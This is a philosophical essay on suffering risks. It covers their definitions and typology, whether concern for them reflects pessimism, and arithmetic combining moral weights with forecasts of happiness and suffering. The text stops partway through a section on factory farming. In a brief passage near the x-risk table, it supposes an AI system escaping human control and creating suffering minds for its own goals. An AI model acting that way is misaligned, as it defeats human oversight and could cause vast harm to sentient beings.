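# Suffering risks: pessimism about the future or a moral commitment to preventing severe suffering?

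## What are suffering risks, and what does pessimism about the future mean?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The idea comes from people who think about the very long run, in which civilisation might spread through space or learn to build artificial minds that can feel. Such a future could hold vastly more sentient beings than have lived up to now. It could be extremely good, but even if only part of it went wrong, it could also contain more suffering than all of history.

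Some people think that preventing severe suffering should come first. Whether they are pessimists depends largely on what "pessimist" means.

### What counts as a suffering risk

Two wordings of the definition are in use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which credits the writer Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013, refers to suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means relative to expected future suffering, counting only the suffering that our actions can affect. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017), on the Center for Reducing Suffering's site, repeats that wording and later describes s-risks as events that would cause astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

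Baumann's second wording compares an event with past suffering, whereas the Center's wording compares it with expected future suffering. Suppose someone expects the future to contain a thousand times as much suffering as the past. An event that added ten times all past suffering would easily count as significant on Baumann's wording, but it would raise her expected total by only one per cent, so she could fairly deny that it was significant on the Center's. Someone who expects a nearly painless future would have to call the same event enormous. So on the Center's wording, the more suffering a person expects, the fewer events qualify. The two wordings usually lead to the same conclusion about the scenarios that people discuss, and Baumann uses them side by side.

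Neither wording includes a probability. An outcome can be an s-risk whether it is likely or very unlikely, just as a large asteroid strike is a risk even though nobody expects one this year.

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) classifies s-risks by how the suffering would come about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing a goal efficiently, and those in charge either don't care about it or won't make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. For example, an advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulations to learn about human psychology, and the simulated people might be able to feel. In an agential s-risk, somebody wants to do harm. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred of an outgroup, vengeance, and an escalating war in which one side threatens to bring about a worst-case outcome to make the other yield. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent.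 An example would be wild animals suffering on many planets as they do on Earth, although Baumann would class this as incidental if human settlers had brought the animals there. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying, since there is no sign of life elsewhere and not much reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. He presents all these scenarios as informed guesses and thinks that ones nobody has thought of yet may account for most of the danger.

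Factory farming is the standard precedent for the incidental kind. People run factory farms because they are the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat, not because they want animals to suffer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and the number reached about 70 billion by 2020. Yet Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has come true, because he writes that the suffering would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

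### The overlap with existential risk

The older and better-known idea is existential risk, or x-risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and a permanent tyranny that kept humanity from ever achieving much would be another.

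The Center on Long-Term Risk objects that this definition lumps together outcomes in which vast numbers of beings suffer and outcomes in which nobody is left to suffer. Baumann's FAQ separates them with a two-by-two table:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **X-risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an x-risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

An AI system that escapes human control could be both an x-risk and an s-risk, because it could end humanity's prospects and create suffering minds in pursuit of its own goals. Extinction that leaves the universe empty is only an x-risk, because all potential is lost but nothing suffers. A thriving civilisation might still create vast suffering by running huge numbers of useful "suffering subroutines", which are parts of computer programs that can themselves suffer. The Center gives a numerical version of this case,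 in which an event creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, or one for every ten billion. The Center counts this as an s-risk because the amount of suffering is astronomical, but not as an x-risk, because a civilisation with that many happy members has hardly failed to fulfil its potential.

Baumann points out, however, that what counts as civilisation's "potential" depends on one's values. Someone might hold that a cosmic future is worth having only if it contains no severe suffering. For that person, the subroutines do curtail civilisation's potential, the bottom left cell of the table is empty, and every s-risk is an x-risk by definition. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a possible future and still put it in different cells.

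Preventing s-risks is a particularly natural priority for people who hold some form of suffering-focused ethics. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) uses the term for views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. These views vary widely, and the category has no sharp boundary. The strictest are forms of negative utilitarianism, which hold that only minimising suffering matters morally. Milder views give happiness some weight but hold that reducing suffering is generally more important. Others combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights or virtues, or apply the priority to politics but not to people's private aims. The definition doesn't include a forecast about the future, so a person could hold any of these views even in a world where suffering was about to disappear.

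### Where the charge comes from

In his FAQ, Baumann addresses whether working on s-risks only makes sense for someone who is very pessimistic about the future. He replies that it is enough to think the probability of a bad outcome is not negligible. His including the question suggests that readers often ask it, and the literature on s-risks has given them some reason to. The Center on Long-Term Risk ends its 2016 essay with a call for cooperation between "future optimists and future pessimists", where the pessimists are evidently the people worried about s-risks. Yet the Center accepts in the same essay that the future will probably contain more happiness than suffering in expectation, which is not pessimism in the usual sense.

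The harsher versions of the charge are aimed at suffering-focused ethics rather than at work on s-risks itself. Vinding (2022) collected several of them in *The dismal dismissal of suffering-focused views*. He defends such views himself and wrote the piece as a complaint, so his sample isn't neutral, but he quotes his opponents by name. In their online textbook on utilitarianism, William MacAskill, Richard Yetter Chappell and Darius Meissner describe views on which a universe full of flourishing lives is no better than a barren rock as "arguably too nihilistic and divorced from humane values to be worth taking seriously". The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that "you would have to be crazy" to prefer a world of merely unproblematic experiences to one of pure happiness. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, as "neurotic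 self-hatred". The YouTuber Robert Miles joked that it was time for another round of "Principled Negative Utilitarianism or Undiagnosed Major Depressive Disorder?" The writer Daniel Faggella said he would call negative utilitarianism "literal cowardice" if he didn't like so many negative utilitarians.

In these remarks, MacAskill and his co-authors are complaining about values, as is Ord. Miller and Miles are talking about the mental health of the people who hold the views, and Faggella is talking about their courage. None of the remarks is about what is going to happen, so someone who thought that advocates of s-risk reduction had the odds wrong would need a different argument.

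It is easy to confuse these complaints. Miller also argued that the philosopher David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, must be mistaken because almost everyone reports being more happy than unhappy. Vinding replies that Benatar has reasons for distrusting such reports. More importantly, Benatar's main claim is that the absence of good things and the absence of bad things differ in value, which a survey of well-being can't refute. Vinding seems right about this, because a survey could be evidence against the claim that most people are miserable, but it can't show how much one person's agony should count against another person's contentment.

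### Four ways of being a pessimist

A pessimist can be someone who expects things to go badly. The word can also mean someone who believes that the bad in life, or in the world, outweighs the good, or that no amount of good can make up for it. Or it can just mean someone who is gloomy by temperament, or someone who has given up. Any one of these four descriptions can be true of a person when the others are false.

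Predictive pessimism is the expectation that things will go badly, though not necessarily that they will get worse. *The Varieties of Pessimism*, a chapter on the philosophical setting of Nietzsche's thought, describes three nineteenth-century ways of denying that history contains significant progress. Schopenhauer held that nothing essential ever changes. The historian Jacob Burckhardt thought that European culture had been declining since its high point in the Italian Renaissance. Burckhardt and Eduard von Hartmann, a philosopher in Schopenhauer's line, also predicted that some things would get worse still. Only this last claim is a forecast of deterioration, and it is the hardest of the three to defend because it requires confidence about future developments.

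Evaluative pessimism is a judgement about how the bad compares with the good. According to the same chapter, by the later nineteenth century "pessimism" had come to mean an extreme version of this judgement, that life is not worth living for anybody in any circumstances. Concern about s-risks doesn't require this view. Someone can think most lives are well worth living and still think that some suffering is so bad that no happiness elsewhere makes up for it. The vocabulary can mislead. Although its title suggests a forecast, Crisp's *Pessimism about the future* uses "optimist" for anyone who believes that the extinction of sentient life on Earth would be bad overall, which is a judgement of value.

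This evaluation can be very different from other kinds of gloom. Hartmann, who called himself a pessimist, agreed with Leibniz that ours is the best of all possible worlds, but added that it was "thoroughly wretched, and worse than none at all". The two claims are consistent because the best available option can still be terrible.

A gloomy temperament may help explain why somebody finds a view attractive, but it has no bearing on whether the view is correct, and a cheerful person can read the evidence and conclude that the odds are dreadful. In Miles's joke, depression produces the ethics, but the influence can also run the other way. The Center on Long-Term Risk remarks that averting future dystopias means regularly contemplating vast amounts of suffering, which is often demotivating and may lead to depression.

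Public critics of pessimism mostly take it to mean giving up. Noam Chomsky has said that we can either be pessimistic, give up and help the worst to happen, or be optimistic and seize the opportunities that exist. Nobody with a conscience would choose pessimism in this sense, and it poorly describes people who spend their careers trying to prevent s-risks.

### Van der Lugt's distinction

The philosopher Mara van der Lugt distinguishes these senses in *Dark Matters* (2021), a history of the argument over suffering and the problem of evil from the late seventeenth century to Schopenhauer. Foster (2023) explains in a review that the book depends on a distinction between future-oriented pessimism, a gloomy view of what is to come, and value-oriented pessimism, which is about how the evils of life weigh against its goods. In another review, Brogi lists some of the questions it addresses, none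 of which requires a prediction about the future: whether our lives contain more evils than goods, whether life is worth living for all of us or for any of us, and whether it is better never to have been.

Van der Lugt holds that the value-oriented sense is the original one. Her essay *Pessimism*, in the magazine *The Philosopher*, recounts how eighteenth-century Jesuits coined "optimism" to mock Leibniz's doctrine of the best of all possible worlds, and then "pessimism" for the opposite view. The dispute was over whether a good God could have made a world with so much pain in it. The French philosopher Pierre Bayle, with whom van der Lugt begins the tradition, said that one hour of real suffering outweighs five or six comfortable days. Taken literally, that is a ratio of roughly a hundred to one, and it involves no forecast. People who work on s-risks argue over similar ratios, applied to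 far larger populations.

A thinker can hold one of these orientations without the other. David Greder, reviewing *Dark Matters* for Reading Religion, describes a disagreement over Rousseau between van der Lugt and the political theorist Joshua Foa Dienstag. Dienstag reads Rousseau as the model pessimist, because Rousseau held that people are born free and that society puts them in chains over time. Van der Lugt replies that Rousseau was not a pessimist about value, because he believed the good of natural freedom outweighs the chains. On these readings, Rousseau thought that things had gone badly but that life was still good. Greder adds that van der Lugt's definition is also meant to stop people from dismissing either side as a mere mood, for example by reducing pessimism to "feeling blue".

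Her value-oriented pessimism is close to evaluative pessimism but also includes an ethical attitude, a refusal to explain suffering away or to tell people who suffer that it is their own doing. Someone could share that attitude and still conclude that the good in the world outweighs the bad.

*Being pluralistic about philosophical pessimism (Part 1)* (2025), a post on Cardiff University's Open for Debate blog, does not accept this division. It defines pessimism as holding both that the human condition is bad and that there is little or no serious prospect of human beings improving it. A pessimist need not despair or expect things to get worse. On this account, someone who finds the present state of the world terrible but thinks technology may well put it right is not a pessimist, whereas van der Lugt could still call her a pessimist about value. Some people who worry about s-risks could see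 things this way. Van der Lugt's division is more useful for them, since it lets us ask about their value judgement and their forecast separately.

### Pessimism without giving up

In *Hopeful pessimism*, a later book about climate change, van der Lugt (2025) takes up the charge of defeatism. According to the abstract, van der Lugt argues that pessimism is compatible with hope, and that what we need to avoid is fatalism or self-serving resignation.

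The introduction, which appeared in Spanish in *Pesimismo con esperanza* (2026), starts with a painting by G. F. Watts of a blindfolded woman sitting on a bare globe, bent over a lyre with one string left. Watts called it *Hope*, though G. K. Chesterton thought that anyone who came across it by chance would guess that its title was *Despair*. Watts said that hope need not imply expectation, and Van der Lugt builds on that remark. She argues that writers who warn against pessimism are really afraid of apathy, and are right to be, but that very few pessimists recommend apathy. Pessimists in her sense often make no confident prediction. They think the future is open, which leaves room for both hope and dread. According to a review in Inside Story, the pessimist expects something bad and hopes that it won't happen.

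Van der Lugt argues that people can keep working without expecting to succeed because they act out of duty and justice as well as confidence. Her main example is Albert Camus. In a passage reproduced in The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (2025), she writes that we must act because "we owe it to our fellow human beings to prevent their suffering", as far as we can. New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* discusses another of her examples, the Warsaw ghetto uprising, whose fighters had every reason to revolt and almost no prospect of winning. She also thinks that pessimists may remain activists for longer, because people who are motivated by the feeling that success is near burn out when it doesn't come.

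The examples show that pessimism and action can go together, because a single case is enough to show this. But a handful of admirable lives can't establish whether pessimists persist longer than optimists, which is a question about human psychology.

*Hope Without God?*, a hostile review in First Things, calls hopeful pessimism a "confusing lexical cul-de-sac." It accuses van der Lugt of making hope a synonym for optimism, rejecting optimism, and then having to invent a vague substitute to keep people from despair. This seems to misread the book, since she distinguishes hope from optimism from the start. The complaint about vagueness is more convincing, because it isn't obvious what hope without any expectation is, or how it differs from plain determination.

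Someone can be pessimistic about s-risks without being a fatalist. Suppose a woman puts the chance of some terrible outcome at 90 per cent and believes that her life's work could bring it down to 89. She is clearly a predictive pessimist, but she has an excellent reason to do that work. A fatalist who also puts the chance at 90 per cent believes that it will stay there whatever anyone does. The two disagree only about whether effort makes a difference. Optimists can be fatalists too. As van der Lugt observes in her essay, people who are convinced that everything will turn out fine whatever they do will also end up doing nothing.

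Asking whether people who worry about s-risks are pessimists therefore combines two questions. The first is what grounds their concern, meaning which belief or value they would have to give up before preventing s-risks stopped being their priority. The second is what they can consistently believe alongside that concern, for example about technology or how well most lives will go. The answers can differ for the same person. Someone may prioritize preventing s-risks entirely because of how bad she thinks extreme suffering is, and also think the odds are poor. Better news wouldn't change her priority, because it doesn't depend on her bleak forecast. Someone else may weigh happiness and suffering equally and have the same priority only because of what he expects to happen, so good enough news ought to change his mind.

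## How do forecasts and moral weights combine to set priorities?

Suppose a donor wants to improve the long-term future and can help prevent either human extinction or s-risks. She needs some idea of how much happiness and suffering the future will contain, and a view about how to weigh one against the other. In a *Summary* of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering*, Southan treats the amounts as a question of measurement and the weighing as a question of philosophy. David Althaus, who co-wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay with Lukas Gloor, proposed putting a number on each. The product of the two numbers roughly indicates whether the future is worth having.

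### The two ratios

A person's moral weight on suffering is the number of units of happiness they think it takes to balance one unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian, who counts equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, has a weight of 1. To find someone's weight, Althaus suggests asking them to imagine a world in which X people live in a utopia free of involuntary suffering but 100 others suffer extremely, and to give the smallest X for which they would create it. Someone who answers 10,000 requires 100 flourishing people for each person in agony, which is a weight of about 100.

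That number applies only to those kinds of happiness and suffering. Althaus imagines a woman who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. No single weight describes both of her answers, but the framework requires one, so it works best for people whose answers are consistently high or consistently low.

The expected ratio is the amount of suffering a person expects in the future divided by the amount of happiness. Someone who expects 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering has an expected ratio of 1/50. Baumann recommends multiplying this ratio by the moral weight the person gives to suffering. If the product is high, he finds it more plausible to focus on s-risks. People who give suffering a low weight or have an optimistic forecast will tend to focus on extinction. He doesn't specify a threshold,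 but we can derive a natural one with simple algebra.

Call the expected happiness H, the expected suffering S and the moral weight w. It takes wS units of happiness to balance the suffering, so the value of the future by this person's lights is H − wS. Count an empty universe as zero. The future is then worth having only if H is greater than wS, and dividing both sides by H turns this into

w × (S/H) < 1.

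The future is worth having only if the expected ratio of suffering to happiness (S/H), multiplied by the moral weight a person gives to suffering, is below one. If the product is exactly one, the person should be indifferent between the future and nothing. The Center's essay states the same condition with the ratio inverted, so that preventing extinction is good by your values only if you expect more happiness per unit of suffering than your weight requires.

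H and S are averages over everything that might happen, and they must be calculated before dividing one by the other. Imagine two equally likely futures, one with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, the other with 1 unit of happiness and 10 of suffering. The average happiness is 500.5 and the average suffering is 5.5, so the expected ratio of suffering to happiness is about 0.01. Averaging the two futures' separate ratios would instead give about 5, and someone who relied on that figure would wrongly reject a very good gamble. A person can therefore think the future is as likely to go badly as to go well and still have a tiny expected ratio, because the good future contains far more happiness than the bad one contains suffering.

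Assigning extinction a value of zero is also a simplification, because human extinction might leave behind wild animals or machines that can suffer. The algebra also counts only happiness and suffering, and leaves out other considerations such as the rights and wishes of people alive now. So a product above one doesn't mean anyone should try to cause extinction. Gloor says that people with such values should not increase extinction risks, and should look for ways of reducing suffering that others can support.

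### Extinction risk as a lottery

The Center compares reducing extinction risk to "buying lottery tickets over the distribution of possible futures". A tiny share of the tickets lead to a future that almost anybody would call a utopia. Other good tickets lead to vast happiness mixed with some serious suffering, as in Omelas, the fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The bad tickets lead to suffering on a scale that has never existed before. A project that only keeps humanity alive makes both the good and the bad futures more likely, without shifting the odds between them.

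The lottery's appeal depends on how much moral weight the buyer gives suffering. Someone with a weight of 1 who expects far more happiness than suffering will want as many tickets as possible. As her weight rises, the Omelas tickets lose value and eventually count as losses, and the terrible tickets lower the average further. When her weight multiplied by the expected ratio of suffering to happiness reaches one, the average ticket is worth nothing to her. The Center advises people with suffering-focused values to work on removing the worst tickets rather than buying more.

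Few projects affect only humanity's chance of survival or only the quality of its future. The Center thinks that making the world more stable would probably improve both. Disaster shelters might save humanity but leave the survivors to rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races. Gloor puts the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would merely delay the settlement of space at roughly 80 to 90 per cent, because he expects survivors to recover. Preventing such a catastrophe would then mostly mean that our civilisation settles space instead of a rebuilt one. He suspects, without much confidence, that ours would produce the better future. Even so, he tentatively concludes that for strongly suffering-focused views this gain is too small to make up for the higher chance of reaching space.

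### Same verdict, opposite reasons

Suppose Ada gives a unit of suffering 100 times the weight of a unit of happiness and expects 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Ben weighs the two equally but expects two units of suffering for every unit of happiness. Multiplying the weight each gives suffering by the ratio of suffering to happiness each expects gives 100 × 1/50 = 2 for Ada and 1 × 2 = 2 for Ben. Because both results are greater than 1, both conclude that the future they expect is worse than nothing.

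| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Moral weight on suffering | 100 | 1 |
| Expected ratio | 1/50 | 2 |
| Product | 2 | 2 |
| Product if both come to expect 10 units of happiness per unit of suffering | 10 | 0.1 |
| Product if both come to accept a weight of 10 | 0.2 | 20 |

Only Ben is a predictive pessimist. Ada expects fifty times as much happiness as suffering, and that forecast counts against her conclusion. If she expected equal amounts and kept the same weight, her product would be 100.

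The last two rows show that the same argument can move Ada and Ben in opposite directions. If a historian convinces both of them that the future will contain ten units of happiness per unit of suffering, Ben stops worrying that the future is worse than nothing, while Ada worries more because she had expected something better. If a philosopher convinces both of them that the right weight is 10, Ada comes to think the future is well worth having, while Ben becomes much more pessimistic about its value.

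Ada's concern depends partly on her forecast. She would change her mind if she came to expect more than 100 units of happiness per unit of suffering. For anyone who gives suffering a finite weight, some forecast would be reassuring, but if the weight is very high, it may be a forecast that nobody could reasonably believe.

### What the product leaves open

Knowing that the future is worth having doesn't tell the donor where to put her money. Suppose she can either raise the chance that civilisation survives by some fraction g, so that g = 0.01 would take it from 80 per cent to 80.8, or remove a fraction f of the suffering that would exist if it did survive. Write p for the chance of survival, and let H and S now be the amounts to expect if civilisation survives. The gain from better odds of survival is g × p × (H − wS). The gain from less suffering is f × p × wS. The p cancels, so removing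 suffering is better if

f × wS > g × (H − wS).

If the future holds, for example, 50 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and she weighs them equally, the condition is f > 49g. Reducing suffering is then the better choice only if the share she can remove is more than 49 times the proportional increase she can make in the chance of survival. If she gives suffering a weight of 10, the condition becomes 10f > 40g, or f > 4g. Her product is then only 0.2, so she thinks the future is well worth having. Yet by her values, a project that removed 5 per cent of the expected suffering would be better than one that raised the chance of survival by 1 per cent. At a weight of 25, a 1 per cent change in either is worth the same.

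So a product below one is no reason by itself to work on extinction. Even if the product is above one, there may be nothing useful to do about s-risks. The f and g that a given sum of money can buy depend on how tractable and neglected each kind of work is.

If the donor could instead raise the amount of happiness by a fraction h, she would gain h × p × H. Dividing the gain from removing one per cent of the suffering by the gain from adding one per cent to the happiness gives wS/H, the same product as before. For Ada and Ben, cutting suffering by one per cent is therefore worth twice as much as increasing happiness by one per cent. For a classical utilitarian who expects happiness to exceed suffering by 50 to 1, it is worth a fiftieth as much. She also gains slightly more from one per cent extra happiness (50) than from one per cent better odds of survival (49). Althaus accordingly warns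 that even people who give suffering a low weight and are optimistic about the future may do better by making the very best futures more likely than by preventing extinction.

### Gloor's two camps

Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice, given what we know about the world. Downside-focused views mainly recommend making bad things less likely, while upside-focused views mainly recommend bringing about very good futures. Classical utilitarianism doesn't treat happiness as more important than suffering, but Gloor calls it upside-focused because he thinks there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. He would call the same theory downside-focused if there were good reason to expect a terrible future and almost no hope of filling it with happiness instead.

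He illustrates the difference with four futures that last equally long. In the first, life on Earth goes on as it is now and nothing suffers anywhere else. In the second, civilisation spreads through space, almost nobody is happy, and a tenth of the population suffers strongly or unbearably. The other two are a flawless paradise on Earth and one that spans many galaxies. People in the two camps can rank all four in the same order and still disagree about how much better one is than the next. On a downside-focused view, the biggest difference is between astronomical suffering and the world as it is. On an upside-focused view, it is between the two paradises, and a paradise on one planet may not even seem especially good.

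The disagreement is clearest in the case of a flawed paradise, where one per cent of people live in constant misery and the rest flourish. People with an upside-focused view would rate it nearly as good as a perfect paradise. Those with a weakly downside-focused view would rate it about as good as the world today, and those with a strongly downside-focused view would place it far along the scale towards astronomical suffering.

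The gaps determine how much a small change in the odds is worth. Gloor supposes that 10 per cent of futures carry on like the present and another 10 per cent contain astronomical suffering. In that case, turning all the business-as-usual futures into paradises would prevent far less suffering than making astronomical suffering one percentage point less likely.

Gloor roughly estimates that a view must treat reducing extreme suffering as about 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness, or maybe 1,000 times, to be downside-focused. He later explained that 100 was his own guess and that he had mentioned 1,000 to be conservative. At lower weights, he thinks priorities become less clear and depend on the details of the view. He also asks readers to treat the numbers with a lot of caution.

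This cut-off differs from the break-even point, which depends only on how much happiness and suffering to expect. The cut-off also depends on how much of each people can affect. Someone whose weight is 10 could be far below Gloor's threshold and still have a particular opportunity to reduce suffering that is better than any alternative.

A reader objected in the comments that the downside-focused camp contains people with very little in common. It can include every kind of negative utilitarian, from those who think only suffering counts to those who merely give happiness less weight, and a classical utilitarian could join them for purely practical reasons. The reader argued that a classical utilitarian and someone who gives suffering slightly more weight belong together because they will agree about the value of almost every outcome, and that it makes little sense to group either of them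 with an absolutist who might prefer that the world did not exist.

Gloor replied that his classification of views already took the facts into account. He thinks moral views fall roughly into two clusters according to the work they recommend for shaping the long-term future, even if their adherents disagree about why. He has since called the distinction crude and allowed that some plausible moral views may not fit on the spectrum. He had already acknowledged that someone who cares a great deal about people alive today, and little about creating new ones, can be downside-focused and still give high priority to preventing extinction, because extinction would kill the people she cares about.

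The reply seems good enough for deciding what to fund, but it doesn't explain why people care about s-risks. Ada and Ben could both be downside-focused, and that label doesn't show whether someone is pessimistic about the future. Gloor himself suspects that disagreements over priorities seldom depend on the probabilities. A strongly suffering-focused person would act on a fairly small chance of disaster, while someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would need a fairly large one.

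### The trouble with units

All this arithmetic assumes that happiness and suffering come in units. To claim that the future will contain fifty times as much happiness as suffering, one has to measure both on a single scale with a zero point and add the amounts across different beings. If one person has two units of suffering and three others have one unit of happiness each, the total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1, a surplus of one unit of happiness. Knutsson (2016), in *Measuring Happiness and Suffering*, points out that most economists reject such sums. Philosophers are somewhat more hopeful, but he doubts that any quantities of happiness and suffering have enough structure to be added.

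The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested measuring happiness and suffering by counting the smallest changes in pleasure or displeasure that a person can perceive, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed the idea. Knutsson objects that someone who can distinguish twice as many grades of pain may only have finer discrimination, and needn't suffer twice as badly. Tännsjö is willing to accept that more sensitive beings count for more. A brain scanner wouldn't resolve the dispute, because someone would first have to decide which process in one brain contains as much suffering as a given process in another contains happiness.

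Another idea is to weigh suffering by each being's own scale. Toby Ord argues that we should go by how much a thing makes others suffer, just as we shouldn't call mushrooms bad for people because we dislike them ourselves. Brian Tomasik replies on his website, Reducing Suffering, that a being doesn't have just one scale. A woman might calmly agree to be tortured for a large enough reward, then during the torture be willing to give up all future happiness to make it stop. Tomasik sees no impartial way to choose between these judgements.

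He also describes how arbitrary the zero point can be. Suppose a simple learning program receives rewards from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 is pleasure, a reward of 0.3 is pain, and the two cancel out. If only a reward of 1 is neutral, nearly everything the program experiences is suffering. The expected ratio for a future full of such programs could therefore be good or very bad, depending on where someone sets the zero point.

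Ord objects to giving suffering extra weight because, without a common unit, he finds it unclear what it could even mean for suffering to matter more than happiness. In a short video, Benthamite replies that we could imagine the happiest brain and the most suffering brain that can be built from the same number of particles, and count the first as one unit of happiness and the second as one unit of suffering. A commenter on *Comparability between suffering and happiness*, the post that contains the video, asked whether this assumes that the two brains are equally far from neutral. The reply was that the example only shows that talk of exchange rates is coherent. That seems right, but a unit based on equal amounts of energy would also be coherent and might give a completely different exchange rate, and neither unit is obviously the one that matters morally.

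Classical utilitarians have this problem too. They want to give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, but without a common unit they can't say which amounts are equal. Weak negative views count happiness but are usually said to count suffering more. In an essay on these views, Knutsson (2016) imagines two people comparing a researcher who has just made the discovery she worked for all her life with a depressed person about to commit suicide. One judges the joy and the misery to be equally intense. The other says the joy is nowhere near as intense, and that matching the misery would take a heroin rush or some happiness that no human has ever felt. Both could then weigh equal amounts equally, but their disagreement about values would now show up in their estimates of how much happiness and suffering there is.

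This directly affects the expected ratio. The Center concedes in a footnote that estimates of the ratio seem meaningless without a stated exchange rate, and says its own discussion treats extreme happiness and extreme suffering as about equally good and bad. That convention is reasonable, but choosing it is a value judgement. Derek Parfit went further and called the word "greater" normative in this context. On his account, a pleasure is greater than a pain if their nature gives us reason to choose having both over having neither.

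### How much of the distinction survives

Without fixed units, Ada can restate her view as Ben's. Suppose she decides that her unit of suffering was too big and divides it into a hundred smaller units. Her weight on each unit drops from 100 to 1, and her expected ratio of suffering to happiness rises from 1/50 to 2. The product is still 2, but she can now describe herself as a classical utilitarian who expects the future to contain twice as much suffering as happiness. She still expects the same events and would choose the same futures.

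Changing the units in this way doesn't change the product, because any change in the weight is offset by an opposite change in the expected ratio. (Moving the zero point can change the product, since it can turn mild pleasures into pains.) But how the product divides into a forecast and a value depends on the units, so we can't conclude from the numbers alone that Ada's concern comes from her values and Ben's from his expectations.

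Ada and Ben still differ. Suppose we describe some possible futures to them without mentioning amounts of happiness or suffering. We say only how many beings exist, of what kinds, how many live as pigs do on factory farms, and how many grow old among friends. We then ask how likely each future is and which ones would be worth bringing about. Ben will give higher odds to the grim futures. Ada will give higher odds to the pleasant ones, but she will reject some futures that Ben would gladly accept. Their answers about likelihood are their forecasts, their answers about worth reflect their values, and no rescaling can make Ada's answers match Ben's.

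Someone who says "I expect more happiness than suffering" is making both a forecast and a value judgement, and listeners can't separate the two until she says how much suffering she would accept for how much happiness. Knutsson thinks that many disputes about whether the future will be good on balance are mainly disputes about values. He is probably right when the disputants expect roughly the same future. But two people who disagree about whether factory farming will die out or spread to other planets have a factual disagreement, however they measure suffering.

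## How bad a forecast does the concern require?

How much we should worry about s-risks depends on how likely they are, as well as on how much weight we give suffering. Baumann requires only that their probability be non-negligible, which is compatible with thinking that a utopia free of suffering is also quite possible. He accepts that our optimism or pessimism affects how concerned we should be, but thinks that only an unusually optimistic person could rule s-risks out entirely.

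A worried person might hold a stronger belief, either that vast suffering is likely, rather than just possible enough to matter, or that the future is bad on balance, with more suffering than happiness in expectation. Either belief can be true without the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a future with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. That future is certain to contain astronomical suffering, but it is overwhelmingly good if happiness and suffering count equally. Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of a surplus of 50 units of happiness and a 10 per cent chance of a surplus of 1,000 units of suffering. The expected value is 45 − 100 = −55, so this future is bad on balance even though things will probably go well.

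Baumann doesn't say how small a probability has to be before it is negligible. That depends partly on the size of the disaster, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million times the suffering now on Earth has an expected value of a thousand times that suffering. Many people distrust this kind of multiplication when the chance is tiny, because anyone can make up a disaster large enough to outweigh the low probability. So it matters a lot whether the arguments for taking s-risks seriously support a probability of one in a hundred or only one in a billion.

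### Many routes to disaster

Baumann's first argument is that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance that at least one will happen may not be small even if each is unlikely. Suppose there are ten independent routes to vast suffering, each with a one per cent chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, so the chance of at least one is about 9.6 per cent. People are bad at this kind of estimate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay cites work by the psychologists Bar-Hillel and Neter, who found that people sometimes judge a whole set of possibilities to be less likely than a single member of it.

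This argument can't turn a tiny probability into a large one, though. The chance that at least one of several events will happen is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If ten routes each have a one in a billion chance, the chance that at least one occurs is at most one in a hundred million.

The routes are also not really independent, because nearly all of them require a civilisation that has spread through space or has enormous computing power. Suppose the chance of such a civilisation is 10 per cent, and that each of the ten routes has a 10 per cent chance if it arises and no chance otherwise. Each route still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one drops from 9.6 per cent, the figure for independent routes, to about 6.5 per cent. Adding more routes could not raise it above 10 per cent.

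Most routes also have several steps. Useful but suffering software becomes an s-risk only if software can suffer, somebody wants to run a vast amount of it, making it painless costs more than they are willing to pay, and nobody stops it later. Baumann says the assumptions behind s-risks are all plausible, and these are. But the combined probability of the four steps is about 6 per cent if each has even odds, and one in ten thousand if each has a one in ten chance. The number of routes is a good reason to raise an initial estimate, but that estimate has to come from somewhere else.

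### Factory farming as a precedent

Factory farming is the best evidence that one of these routes is realistic, because it shows that people have already followed it some way. Baumann treats it as one instance of a general habit of choosing the cheapest solution to a problem, often regardless of how much suffering it involves. The Center makes the same point about technology in general, which it says has been good for humans but bad for the animals they use.

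Optimists about the future accept much of this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, estimate that at any moment there are three to four times as many farmed land animals as people, and about 13 times as many farmed fish. They estimate that 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, and think conditions there probably make those animals' lives not worth living.

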